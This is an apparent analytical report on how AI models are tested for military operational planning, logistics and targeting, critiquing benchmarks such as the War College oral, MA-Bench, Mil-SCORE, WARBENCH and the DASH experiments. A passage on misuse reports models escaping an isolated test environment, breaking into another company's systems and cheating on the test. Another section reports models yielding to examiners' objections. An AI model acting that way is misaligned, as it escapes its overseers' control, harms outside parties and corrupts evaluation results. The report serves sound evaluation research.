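# Measuring AI capability for military operational planning and logistics

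## Military planning, logistics and targeting, and what AI "uplift" means

Operational planning is the work of deciding how a military force will use its people, time and supplies over a campaign. It sits between grand strategy, which concerns what a government wants from a war, and the conduct of a single fight. For most of its history, groups of officers did this work slowly, with maps and tables of figures. Armed forces now hand some of it to large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can draft, summarise and, with the right software attached, calculate. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, mention that the US military has connected Anthropic's model Claude to its intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, where it helps analyse intelligence and rank possible targets. They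 also note that, because of secrecy, there is little public evidence of how well end-to-end automated planning systems perform.

It is hard to say how much a model adds without knowing what planners do. In an invented example, a force must reopen a damaged port within ten days. A sunken barge blocks the channel, the cranes are broken, and hostile fighters in the hills can reach the only road in.

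### From strategy to a written order

Armed forces divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, a government decides that reinforcements and relief supplies should arrive by sea. At the operational level, a joint commander (one with land, sea and air forces) turns that decision into a task with a deadline, such as making a port usable by day ten, and assigns the resources. At the tactical level, a diving team lifts a sunken barge and an infantry company guards a bridge. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026), a primer for people who write campaign plans, concentrates on the large regional headquarters and the joint commands beneath them. Skill at one level may not carry over to another. For example, an officer who is good at siting roadblocks may not know how many ships a campaign needs each month.

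Park and colleagues break planning into mission analysis, developing courses of action, analyzing them, and making a decision. A course of action is one candidate plan for reaching the commander's objective. The US Army's version of planning, the military decision-making process, also has separate steps for comparing courses of action and for writing the order.

The staff begins with mission analysis, working out what the task demands, what limits apply and what resources the force has. For the port, they decide that "reopen" means one cargo ship unloading at one berth on day ten. Clearing the barge takes five days and inspecting the berth takes one, so the heavy equipment must reach the quay by the end of day three. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the ground, assess what the fighters in the hills can do, and predict what they will try. Park and colleagues warn that mistakes at this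 stage carry through to every later step, as would happen if the officers wrongly concluded that the fighters would leave the road alone.

Next the staff develops several courses of action, which should differ substantially. They might truck all the equipment in by road, or land it from the sea on a nearby beach, which avoids the fighters but fails in heavy surf. Or they might leave the barge where it is and ferry cargo ashore in shallow boats, which brings in less each day but can start sooner.

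The staff then wargames each option, usually with one officer playing the opponent. This officer responds to the road plan by closing the road on days two and three. Half the equipment arrives late, so clearing cannot start until day six and the first ship docks on day twelve. The staff then either fixes the plan, for example by posting guards along the vulnerable stretch, or rates it lower.

The staff then compares the plans on the criteria the commander has set, which are time, risk and demand on supplies. The commander chooses, and might take the road plan with extra guards and keep the boats as a fallback. The staff then writes the order, which gives each unit its task, timings and role in the overall plan.

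### What the supply plan takes from the order

Planners can't work out how many trucks the force needs until the commander has chosen between the port and the beach. Suppose the force at the port uses 120 tonnes of food, water and fuel a day, a truck carries ten tonnes, and the depot is a day's drive away. Twelve trucks must arrive each day and each round trip takes two days, so ordinary supply needs 24 trucks. The clearing equipment weighs 600 tonnes, or sixty loads, which thirty more trucks can deliver by the end of day three by making the trip twice. If the commander had chosen the beach, the force would not need those thirty trucks but would be short of landing craft.

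The deployment plan sets the order in which people and equipment arrive, and order matters as much as quantity. If crane mechanics arrive several days before their spare parts, they use up food during that time but can't repair anything.

Planners call logistics contested when an opponent attacks the supply routes. If the road closes for two days, 240 tonnes fail to arrive, so the force needs that much in stock at the port beforehand. This arithmetic has a right answer, but planners must judge whether and when the fighters will close the road, and the size of the reserve depends on that judgement.

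### The targeting cycle

Suppose those fighters have a rocket team that threatens the convoys. Deciding whether to act against it, and how, belongs to targeting, which runs alongside planning and draws on the same guidance from the commander. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance.
2. Analysts develop possible targets, and a board validates them.
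3. Staff work out which lawful actions could have the desired effect.
4. The commander approves a list in order of priority.
5. The land, sea and air commands plan and carry out their missions.
6. Assessors judge whether the action had the intended effect.

A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff lists the same six under nearly the same names.

The larger cycle contains a faster one, which soldiers often call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. For example, a surveillance aircraft detects a vehicle that may carry rockets (find). Operators identify the vehicle and establish its location (fix), then keep watching it and any civilians nearby (track). Staff check the restrictions, choose a means suited to the desired effect and obtain final approval (target). The force acts and monitors the result (engage), uses any opening this creates, such as a chance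 to move a convoy (exploit), and judges whether it needs to act again (assess).

Staff have more time in deliberate targeting, where they work on known targets well ahead, than in dynamic targeting, where they respond to something that has just appeared, usually within the current 24 hours. In both cases, validation means checking a target against the commander's intent, international law and the rules of engagement, and checking the credibility of the sources behind it. Commanders also keep a no-strike list of protected places and objects. Software that finds vehicles faster does not by itself help with these checks, and may give the same few lawyers more candidate targets to review.

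The right answer can vary by country. Under the NATO text, staff who are unsure whether a normally civilian object is serving a military purpose presume that it is not. The United States entered a formal reservation because it holds that customary law contains no such presumption. An examiner who asks a model about a warehouse of uncertain use beside the port therefore needs to say whose doctrine applies before marking the answer.

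### Wargames and computer simulations

Ministries and research institutes run larger versions of the staff's quick wargame of the road plan, lasting days and involving dozens of players. Both are wargames because people make the decisions and then deal with the consequences inside the game. In a computer simulation, software calculates what happens from rules and starting figures, such as how fast convoys move and how many trucks break down. An analyst can run a simulation of the port road ten thousand times and plot how often the equipment arrives by day three. A wargame usually happens once or a few times, and is useful for showing what the players thought of and why.

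Neither wargaming nor other forms of study are enough on their own. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the wargame designer Peter Perla's "cycle of research", which combines them, and warns against designing a whole force from games. Language models blur the old division somewhat, because a model can take a player's role and play ten thousand times. This does not establish that its choices indicate what people would do.

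### Uplift

The uplift from a model is how much better a given actor does a given task with it than with the best tools that actor would otherwise have:

U = E[quality | actor, task, with the model] − E[quality | same actor, same task, best other tools]

E stands for the expected value, meaning the average over many attempts, and the vertical bar means "given". The second term is the baseline, which is easy to get wrong. A planner without a language model still has spreadsheets, search engines, scheduling software, colleagues and perhaps an older model. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examined possible uses in logistics and found it unclear whether language models would add much to the inventory tools that armed forces already have. The paper relied mostly on conversations with a Microsoft assistant whose model was trained on data up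 to October 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's models. Existing tools are still the right comparison, because a test whose baseline is a planner with a blank sheet of paper will overstate how much the model helps.

Every term in the formula also depends on the actor. Quality here is the share of port plans that experienced graders judge viable, meaning the force could carry them out with the people and time it has and within its rules. The port and the figures below are invented.

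| Actor | Best other tools | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice group with no military training | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Small state with engineers but few planners | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Trained staff of a large army | 85% | 88% | 3 points |

The novices gain because the model's drafts include things they would have missed, such as tides and berth inspections, but they gain less than they might because they cannot tell a sound draft from a plausible bad one. The small state has people who know the port and will catch a silly answer, but nobody who has scheduled an operation like this before, and the model makes up for that missing experience. The trained staff would have produced a decent plan without the model. Reporting the ratio of the two scores instead of the difference would show a tenfold gain for the novices and make them look like the main worry, although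 four in five of their plans still fail.

Labels such as "trained staff" are also imprecise. Scott (2024) writes in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* that many planners in US Army battalions are young and inexperienced, and that the officers meant to teach them often lack experience too. A model that raises one trained staff's score by three points could therefore raise another's by twenty, even within the same army.

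Viability is only one dimension of quality. Speed is the hours from receiving the task to issuing the order. Scale is how many such plans a staff can manage at once, such as for five ports instead of one. Cost covers money and staff time, and expertise is the least training an actor needs to reach a given standard. The ranking of actors can reverse from one dimension to another. If the trained staff's order takes twelve hours with the model instead of thirty-six, its uplift in speed is large, and the day saved, out of ten, could decide whether the port opens on time. Combining the dimensions into one score requires weights, which would be the evaluator's opinion, so it seems better to report the dimensions separately.

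An average score also doesn't show how much the plans vary in quality. A model that writes excellent plans nine times in ten but leaves out fuel on the tenth may still have a high average, yet that failure rate matters to a commander who gets only one attempt.

### Buying, misuse and behaviour

People "evaluating a military AI" may be asking any of three questions. A procurement officer wants to know whether a tool is good enough to buy, which depends on its price, how well the buyer's own staff work with it, and how often it fails. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what the model would add to what others, such as a small state or novices, could already do. A third group studies how a model is inclined to behave, for instance whether it invents figures, favours escalation or ignores instructions.

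An answer to one of these questions can badly mislead about the others. If a model refuses to help with the port because the request mentions hostile fighters, the procurement officer will send it back. But the refusal is evidence of the model's inclination, not of what it could do for a user who reworded the request or trained the refusal away. Conversely, the trained staff's three points might not justify the price, even though the same model greatly expands what the small state can do.

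*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, distinguishes a model's ability from its behaviour. A model can help a malicious user simply by being obedient, and a disobedient model can be harmless. Some incidents involve both the ability to do something harmful and the tendency to do it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

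### Distance to harm

Musheno also describes misuse in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate: expertise, money, materials, access, personnel and authority. Most actors already have some rungs, and a model can add some of the missing ones. The actor's distance to harm is the remaining gap between the top of the ladder and the gate.

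Reopening a port is harmless in itself, and relief agencies need it done, but an invader might want the port to land a second wave of troops. Even with a perfect plan, the novices would still have no divers, trucks or ships, so the model barely brings them closer to carrying out the operation. The small state has all of those but lacked a schedule, so the model may make the operation possible. The large army could already do it, and the model changes its speed and scale. The novices' 18 points in the table therefore look more significant than they are.

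CSIS accordingly recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. An evaluation should record six things:

- the harmful outcome and its threshold;
- the actor and what it already has;
- the bottleneck that the model weakens;
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human steps and physical constraints that remain;
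- whether the same ability also helps defenders.

However, the scheme has no units, and "distance" suggests that the rungs are interchangeable when most aren't. For example, planning skill can't make up for a missing dredger. The scheme works better as a checklist of what an actor still lacks than as a numerical score.

### Elicitation, proxy tasks and construct validity

The uplift formula requires a measure of quality "with the model", which depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A single typed question about the port might produce a page of generalities. The same model with tide tables, a road map, a scheduling program and ten tries might produce an order that a staff could use. A low score can therefore reflect either a weak model or too little elicitation. CSIS also counts the user's expertise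 among the things that shift a score, so if an evaluator writes expert prompts on behalf of novices, the result no longer shows what novices could do with the model.

For dangerous subjects, evaluators often prefer a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because success at it should predict success at the real one. One candidate is reopening a port after a hurricane, which keeps the barge, cranes and trucks but removes the opponent. That change raises a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The hurricane task probably measures scheduling well, but it can't show how a planner copes with someone trying to disrupt the schedule.

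Two biology results reported by CSIS suggest that AI can help people write a plan without helping them carry it out, at least for the people and models tested. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Most tests of military planning assess only the written plan, so they don't show whether AI would help people carry it out.

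## Written and oral examinations of models

Examinations are the easiest tests of military skill to run, because an evaluator needs questions, a marking scheme and someone to apply it, but no troops, simulator or second group of planners for comparison. Examinations vary widely in how closely they resemble planning. The model's task may be anything from picking the right rule out of three options to reading a long packet of orders and intelligence and telling the commander what the problem is.

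### The War College oral

The US Army War College gives its senior officers an oral exam when they finish their core courses. Faculty who have not taught the student choose three questions from a list of twelve that the student has already seen. For each question, the student makes notes, speaks for five minutes and takes ten minutes of follow-up questions, which can go in any direction. The examiners grade how well the student integrates ideas from the curriculum, thinks strategically and communicates. A student needs at least a B in all three to pass, and anyone who fails twice goes before a review board.

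In February and March 2026 the college gave this examination to four commercial models, by voice, in a pilot named MilBench. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, describe how three faculty panels, with eight examiners between them, each questioned all four. Every model heard the same opening script and then two or three questions from the official list, without having seen the syllabus or the readings. One question concerned a US strategy for keeping hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere. (An unrelated MilBench, which Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, introduced, tests knowledge of the Army.)

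All four models passed. On the college's scale an A is worth 4.0 and a B+ about 3.3.

| Model | Mean grade | Standard deviation | Range | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 0.32 | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 0.27 | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 0.29 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 0.26 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

Claude usually set out a framework before answering, and with one panel it spoke for nine or ten minutes at a time. The other models typically stopped after 30 to 60 seconds. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and referred to course material it had never seen. Gemini presented the Army's operating concept as the joint one. Its voice also became garbled ten to fifteen minutes into each session. Grok began well but later answered in fragments, in a tone one panel called flippant.

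### How much the grades can bear

ChatGPT's lowest score, 2.67, is a B-, which would be a failing mark for a student in that category. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have failed a single category, but they count the result as a pass because its combined grades never fell below a B, a slightly easier standard than the one students face.

All eight examiners knew they were grading AI, and it is unclear whether this raised or lowered the grades. One examiner who used language models occasionally found them better than expected, while frequent users rated them below average. Another gave every model grades in the A range, then rated them below average to failing in a later survey. One comment ranked a model with the top students that the examiner had met in the past five years, while the harshest judged that a model had only just passed. Six of the eight rated the models average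 or better compared with graduating students, but they relied on memory because no panel examined a group of students alongside the models.

The statistics are also shakier than they look. Boyce and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between models with the scatter within each model's grades, and got a probability below 0.001 that Claude's lead was luck. (The degrees of freedom they report imply 58 scores, although the table's add up to 57.) The calculation treats every score as a separate piece of evidence. But Claude's 16 scores came from at most eight people in three panels, so some people graded the same performance more than once. An examiner who liked an answer's strategic thinking probably liked its communication too. A standard correction for this is

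n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of scores, m the number from each panel and ρ the correlation between scores from the same panel. With 16 scores, about five per panel, and a guess of 0.5 for ρ, Claude has the equivalent of about five independent scores. If the same holds for the other models, the 0.60-point lead is about three standard errors, and the probability of luck rises to something like one in a hundred. So Claude probably did do best, especially as it came top with every panel. The published figure makes this look more certain than it is.

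It is harder to say what Claude was best at. Sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour, and a candidate who speaks for nine minutes has more chances to bring in a third course or an opposing view, both of which earn marks. ChatGPT kept its answers to about half a minute even when the examiners asked for at least five minutes. That might reflect a weakness in its knowledge, but it might equally be a setting in a voice product made for casual conversation. War Room's *Can AI Pass the U.S. Army War College Comprehensive Exam?*, a recorded discussion with Boyce and Nagl, attributes the decline of all four models under long questioning to technical computing limits. The gap between first and last might well have been smaller in a typed examination.

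### Talking about strategy and making a plan

The rubric has no line for viability. A candidate could earn an A for explaining why ports matter in a campaign without working out how many trucks must reach one by day three. Boyce and colleagues are clear that the examination tests whether someone has an adequate grasp of strategic frameworks, and not how they decide when the consequences are serious. (The college's own wargames, which come closer to staff work, showed the models in a worse light.)

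All four models gave way when an examiner disagreed with them in follow-up questions. Claude, for example, conceded at once when challenged about a planning error. This matters for planning because a staff officer who changes a supply estimate whenever a superior objects is not much use, even if the first estimate was good. However, the examiners did not systematically challenge correct answers, so the grades are not enough to tell whether a model accepts only valid corrections or accepts anything.

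*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is a written examination that comes much closer to the work of a planning staff. It tested twenty models on mission analysis, the first step of planning. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, including an order, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. In one crisis, American forces must protect civilians in Cuba while quietly preparing for a regime change that the President has not approved. A good brief must point out this tension and keep the two tasks separate. The marking scheme lists this as a judgement the planner must infer, although one of the documents states it almost word for word.

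The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. Each carries a weight of 9, 5 or 2 depending on its importance, and the model loses 5 or 9 points for specific mistakes, such as treating a tentative judgement as a fact. The score is

S = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / (weight of all requirements)

A brief on reopening the damaged port might include the day-three deadline for heavy equipment (9 points) and the berth inspection (2), omit the reserve stock (5), and present a rumour about the fighters as confirmed (−5). With a maximum of 16 points, it would score (9 + 2 − 5) / 16, or 0.38. Without the rumour, it would score 0.69.

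The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.57. Across all the models, the pass rate was 58% for requirements that a single document states outright, 49% for those that need several facts together and 33% for those the planner must infer. The models were weakest at saying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%), and they also did poorly on forces and resources (41%). About 60% of missed requirements were plain omissions and fewer than 2% involved a wrong or unsupported statement, so a busy reader checking such a brief for errors would find few of its faults.

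The 62% score doesn't show how the models compare with a competent staff, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. A colonel's brief would lose marks too, perhaps a lot of them. The four planners who checked the marking also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The setup held the models back somewhat. Each wrote its brief in one go, usually at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 3,000 words, and some of what it left out may not have fitted. However, the models were still weak on forward-looking items in the 285 briefs that never reached the limit. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in mid-sentence, and without those nine its score was level with that of Claude Opus 5. An evaluator worried about misuse should use the score that excludes the nine briefs, though the filter would matter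 to a buyer.

### How a ten-step limit sank a model

In *Mil-SCORE*, Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026) show how a testing setup can badly hinder a model. They had experts write more than a hundred questions about an unclassified operation order used for military training, along with its maps and data files. They tested models on sixty of these, twenty in each of three tiers. First-tier questions require a single fact, such as a position on a map. Second-tier questions require comparing several facts from one source. Third-tier questions require combining the order, the maps and the data, often to judge a plan or a hypothetical change to it.

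| Questions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier (20) | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Second tier (20) | 60% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Third tier (20) | 75% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| All (60) | 58.3% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 21.7% |

These results are strange. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored far below GPT-4o, which is more than a year older, and on the hardest questions it also scored below Haiku, a smaller model from the same family. Two models had their best scores on the questions that should have been hardest.

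The explanation is how the models accessed the documents. None of the documents were in the prompt, so a model had to call one tool to list the files, another to read a few pages of the order, a third to see the first rows of a spreadsheet and a fourth to load a map. To save money, Palnitkar and colleagues allowed ten steps per question, counting each tool call or turn of thinking as a step. A model that had not answered by then was marked wrong.

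Suppose a question requires five tool calls: one for the file list, two to read the order, and one each for a spreadsheet and a map. A model that only makes the calls answers on step six. A model that spends a step describing its plans before each call has used all ten steps once it loads the map, so it never answers. According to Palnitkar and colleagues, GPT-4o worked in the first way and Sonnet in the second. They also put Gemini in the second group, which is hard to reconcile with its 70% on the third tier.

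The chance of a correct answer is the product of two things:

P(correct) = P(finishes) × P(correct, given that it finishes)

Sonnet's zero on the third tier could come from a first factor near zero. In that case, the score provides almost no evidence about the second factor, which is the one that concerns military reasoning. The paper mentions that many runs hit the limit but doesn't give a count, so readers can't calculate the second factor.

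The odd order of scores across the tiers has a similar cause. Third-tier questions obviously needed the files, so models opened them. First-tier questions sounded trivial, so models often answered from general knowledge and got them wrong, or left out the boxed answer that the marking required. Second-tier questions often needed two texts, and models stalled after reading one. In the paper's table, Sonnet is the only model whose lowest score was on the top tier, although the paper concludes that models struggle especially with the higher tiers.

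Fixing the step limit takes little work compared with building the test. An evaluator can raise the limit until scores stop improving, tell the model how many steps remain, and report unfinished questions separately from wrong ones. A ten-step limit would be reasonable for a buyer who could only run the model for ten steps. For someone estimating what a determined user could get out of Sonnet, the 21.7% figure is close to useless, and it errs in the dangerous direction by understating what the model can do.

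There are other reasons to be cautious even about GPT-4o's score. All sixty questions concern one scenario, and the margin of error with that many questions is about 12 points either way, so GPT-4o and Gemini are effectively tied. The marking method accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so it could accept "120" when the correct answer was "12". The paper also lists the tested models in three places, and each list is different.

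### Drafting plans within the law

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models write plans. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and put the model in command of one side in a limited engagement. They scored each plan out of ten, with three points for prioritizing targets correctly, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. WARBENCH therefore tests tactics more than operational planning.

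A second set of marks covered the law of armed conflict. Military lawyers turned principles such as proportionality (expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain) into checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of the situations where the law applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%, and the weakest of the large models, Llama 4 Maverick, in 75.6%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in between 31% and 38.5%. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models further by storing their numbers less precisely, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. This matters because a unit without a reliable connection would be most likely to use a small, compressed model.

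The tactical marks are less reliable. The three models that acted as judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also contestants, and in both groups of large models the judges finished ahead of every other model. They may have deserved it, but the margins are small. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged about 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't a judge, about 0.77. Each judge supplies a third of the mark, so GPT-5.4 Pro could have produced that gap by overrating its own plans by just 0.06. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios and found 89% agreement on average, but they compared legal verdicts, not tactical marks.

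No officers took the test either, so there is no human score to show whether the models coped badly with missing information. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences from a scenario, Claude's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.52, which they describe as a collapse, but an officer who lost that much of the briefing would also write a worse plan. The results for contradictory reports seem more informative. Claude scored 0.48 when 40% of the information was contradicted, against 0.74 when the same share was missing, and the models tended to follow one report without flagging the conflict.

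WARBENCH also includes a published example of a plan that reads well but wouldn't work. DeepSeek's answer discusses the law of war at length, which might have impressed a marker with a checklist of legal terms, but its central deception depends on the enemy fearing something that the scenario's weather made impossible.

Knowing the rules is much easier than applying them in a plan. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US law of war manual, training material on rules of engagement, and the ethics regulation for defence staff. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. The score is the share of correct answers, and refusals count as failures. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the top score of 95.4%, but even GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the first wave of chatbots, scored 89.6%, and last-placed Mistral 7B scored 81.1%.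 Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

A test on which an obsolete model gets nine in ten questions right can't do much to distinguish current models. Some questions are also easy to guess. In a sample question about civilian casualties, the two wrong options contain the phrases "regardless of military advantage" and "without restriction", and a careful test-taker would reject both without having read the manual. Another sample question concerns the paperwork for a general's financial disclosure. Johns and colleagues say that the test doesn't measure long-term planning or coordination over several steps. It can identify a model that doesn't know the rules at all, or one that refuses lawful questions because they contain words like "engage". Refusals were rare, at 1.7% for the worst model.

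### Do famous battles leak?

Examination scenarios drawn from well-known battles may test a model's memory rather than its planning ability. Models are trained on a large part of the public internet, which includes histories, staff college essays and legal commentary on most of these battles. A model that produces a good plan may be recalling what the winning general did or what critics later said the loser should have done.

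To check whether models had memorised the scenarios, Li and colleagues gave them the start of each one to continue, and discarded any scenario where a model clearly recalled the historical record. They then applied a statistical test for memorised text, but it needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, and companies don't release these for closed models. The three highest-scoring models were closed, so they received only the first, weaker check.

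Some scenarios seem to have remained recognisable despite being disguised. The closed models all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though the names had been removed, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region with similar violence. The simplest explanation is that the closed models recognised the conflict. The one scenario printed in full is modelled on a 2008 battle for the capital of Chad. It keeps the time of year, the name of a regional wind, the types of tank and helicopter, and the distance the rebels had travelled, so someone who follows African politics could probably identify the battle.

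In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) tested more directly whether models recognize historical battles. They removed names, dates and places from descriptions of ten battles and asked the models to identify them. The models got all ten wrong, often by centuries or continents. This is some evidence against memorization, but a model can learn the lesson of a battle and reuse it without being able to name the source. A better test would change the fact that decided the real battle, for instance by making a river fordable, and see whether the model changes its plan. If it still recommends what worked historically, it is probably relying on memorized history.

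MA-Bench uses invented crises, and its packets were kept off the internet until after the tests so that models could not train on them beforehand. The places and doctrine are real because planners are supposed to know them. Scale AI has now published the packets and the marking scheme, so later models may train on both, and anyone who reuses the test in 2027 will have to check whether the models they are testing did.

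### How little testing there is

CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, argues that armed forces are buying language models without good ways to tell whether they work. Their search of a large preprint archive found that the number of studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological weapons, leaving very few on planning, supply or command. Jensen and Atalan want evaluators to treat a model like a junior staff officer and judge whether it can interpret a commander's intent when the situation is unclear.

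The count is rough. It covers only public papers, so it misses whatever defence ministries test in secret, and one good test may be more useful than fifty poor ones. CSIS also has a stake in the argument, because the article launches its own Defense Benchmarking Suite and CSIS developed the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* with Scale AI. Still, the tests in this field support much of the complaint. Even the newer ones often test something close to recall. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses about 3,600 questions generated from US doctrine and a decade of defence news. MA-Bench comes closest to testing for the kind of junior officer that Jensen and Atalan have in mind.

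The results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, which led both the War College oral and WARBENCH, has successors, as do ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are older still, and many of the models ARMOR tested were out of date when the paper appeared in May 2026. MA-Bench is the most current, but newer versions have already replaced the Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra it tested. An old model's high score is still informative, since its successors can probably do at least as well, but a low score is little evidence of what is possible now.

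Jensen and Atalan's most useful recommendation is to measure uplift, the difference between how well people perform with a model and without one. An examination measures neither, because it grades a model working alone. Doumanas and colleagues had military officers answer the same questions as the models, which most studies don't do, but they didn't test officers using a model. Suppose an officer and a model would each make 60% of the judgements that a good brief needs. Together they could produce a nearly complete brief if they miss different judgements and the officer can tell which of the model's suggestions to keep, but they would gain nothing from working together if they miss the same ones.

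## Timed comparisons of AI tools and human planners

In 2025 the US Air Force tested both people and software in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams built tools for one kind of decision, and air battle managers worked through simulated problems in Las Vegas.

Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight and have minutes to decide. At the damaged port, a battle manager might choose which aircraft protects a convoy but wouldn't work out how many trucks the force needs. DASH is therefore only indirect evidence about operational planning, but it provides a human score, which most of the examinations lacked.

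### DASH-1: seven times faster on the second run

In the first experiment, in April 2025, crews had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that US and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario with only their existing tools and training. They then faced similar but not identical scenarios with new software written by four companies and an Air Force team. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were on par with people's.

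The unaided run always came first, so the crews had more practice by the time they used the software. Practice alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold increase in speed, but it could explain part of it. The crews had also spent the sprint telling developers how to improve the software, so they knew it better than a new user would. If half the crews had started with the software, analysts could have separated its effect from that of practice.

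It's also unclear whether the software or the people handled the extra problems. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes this as a doubling of the number of problems that people could address. The difference matters because the software's extra responses help a crew only if it has time to read them.

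### DASH-2: two accounts of the same experiment

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for the task. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, though this was estimated afterwards, not tested.

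Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, a member of the team behind DASH, was more guarded. He told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the software's were viable (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). As an example, he described a tool that chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

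Both accounts can be true. General Claude didn't say how many of the people's three plans were viable, and accuracy "on par" with people could mean that both were right 95% of the time or only half the time. Even if the error rates were equal, the errors could still differ in seriousness. Breaking Defense described the software's mistakes as subtle, and noticing that a plan uses the wrong sensor for the weather takes more expertise than noticing an absurd mistake.

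The published speeds are harder to reconcile. Breaking Defense put the software at 400 times faster than people, based on plans per minute. Comparing the times taken to produce a full set of plans makes it 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). An airman who took part said in the same article that his crew took about ten minutes without the software, not 16. These figures may describe different things, such as the software's running time and the time until a person decides. The gain would be sixteen-fold if people took 16 minutes without the software and one minute with it, but that is a guess.

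### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3, which began in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action. The tasks included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and the military participants came from the US, Canada and the UK. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's broad guidance to spreadsheets on how well particular missiles and jammers work.

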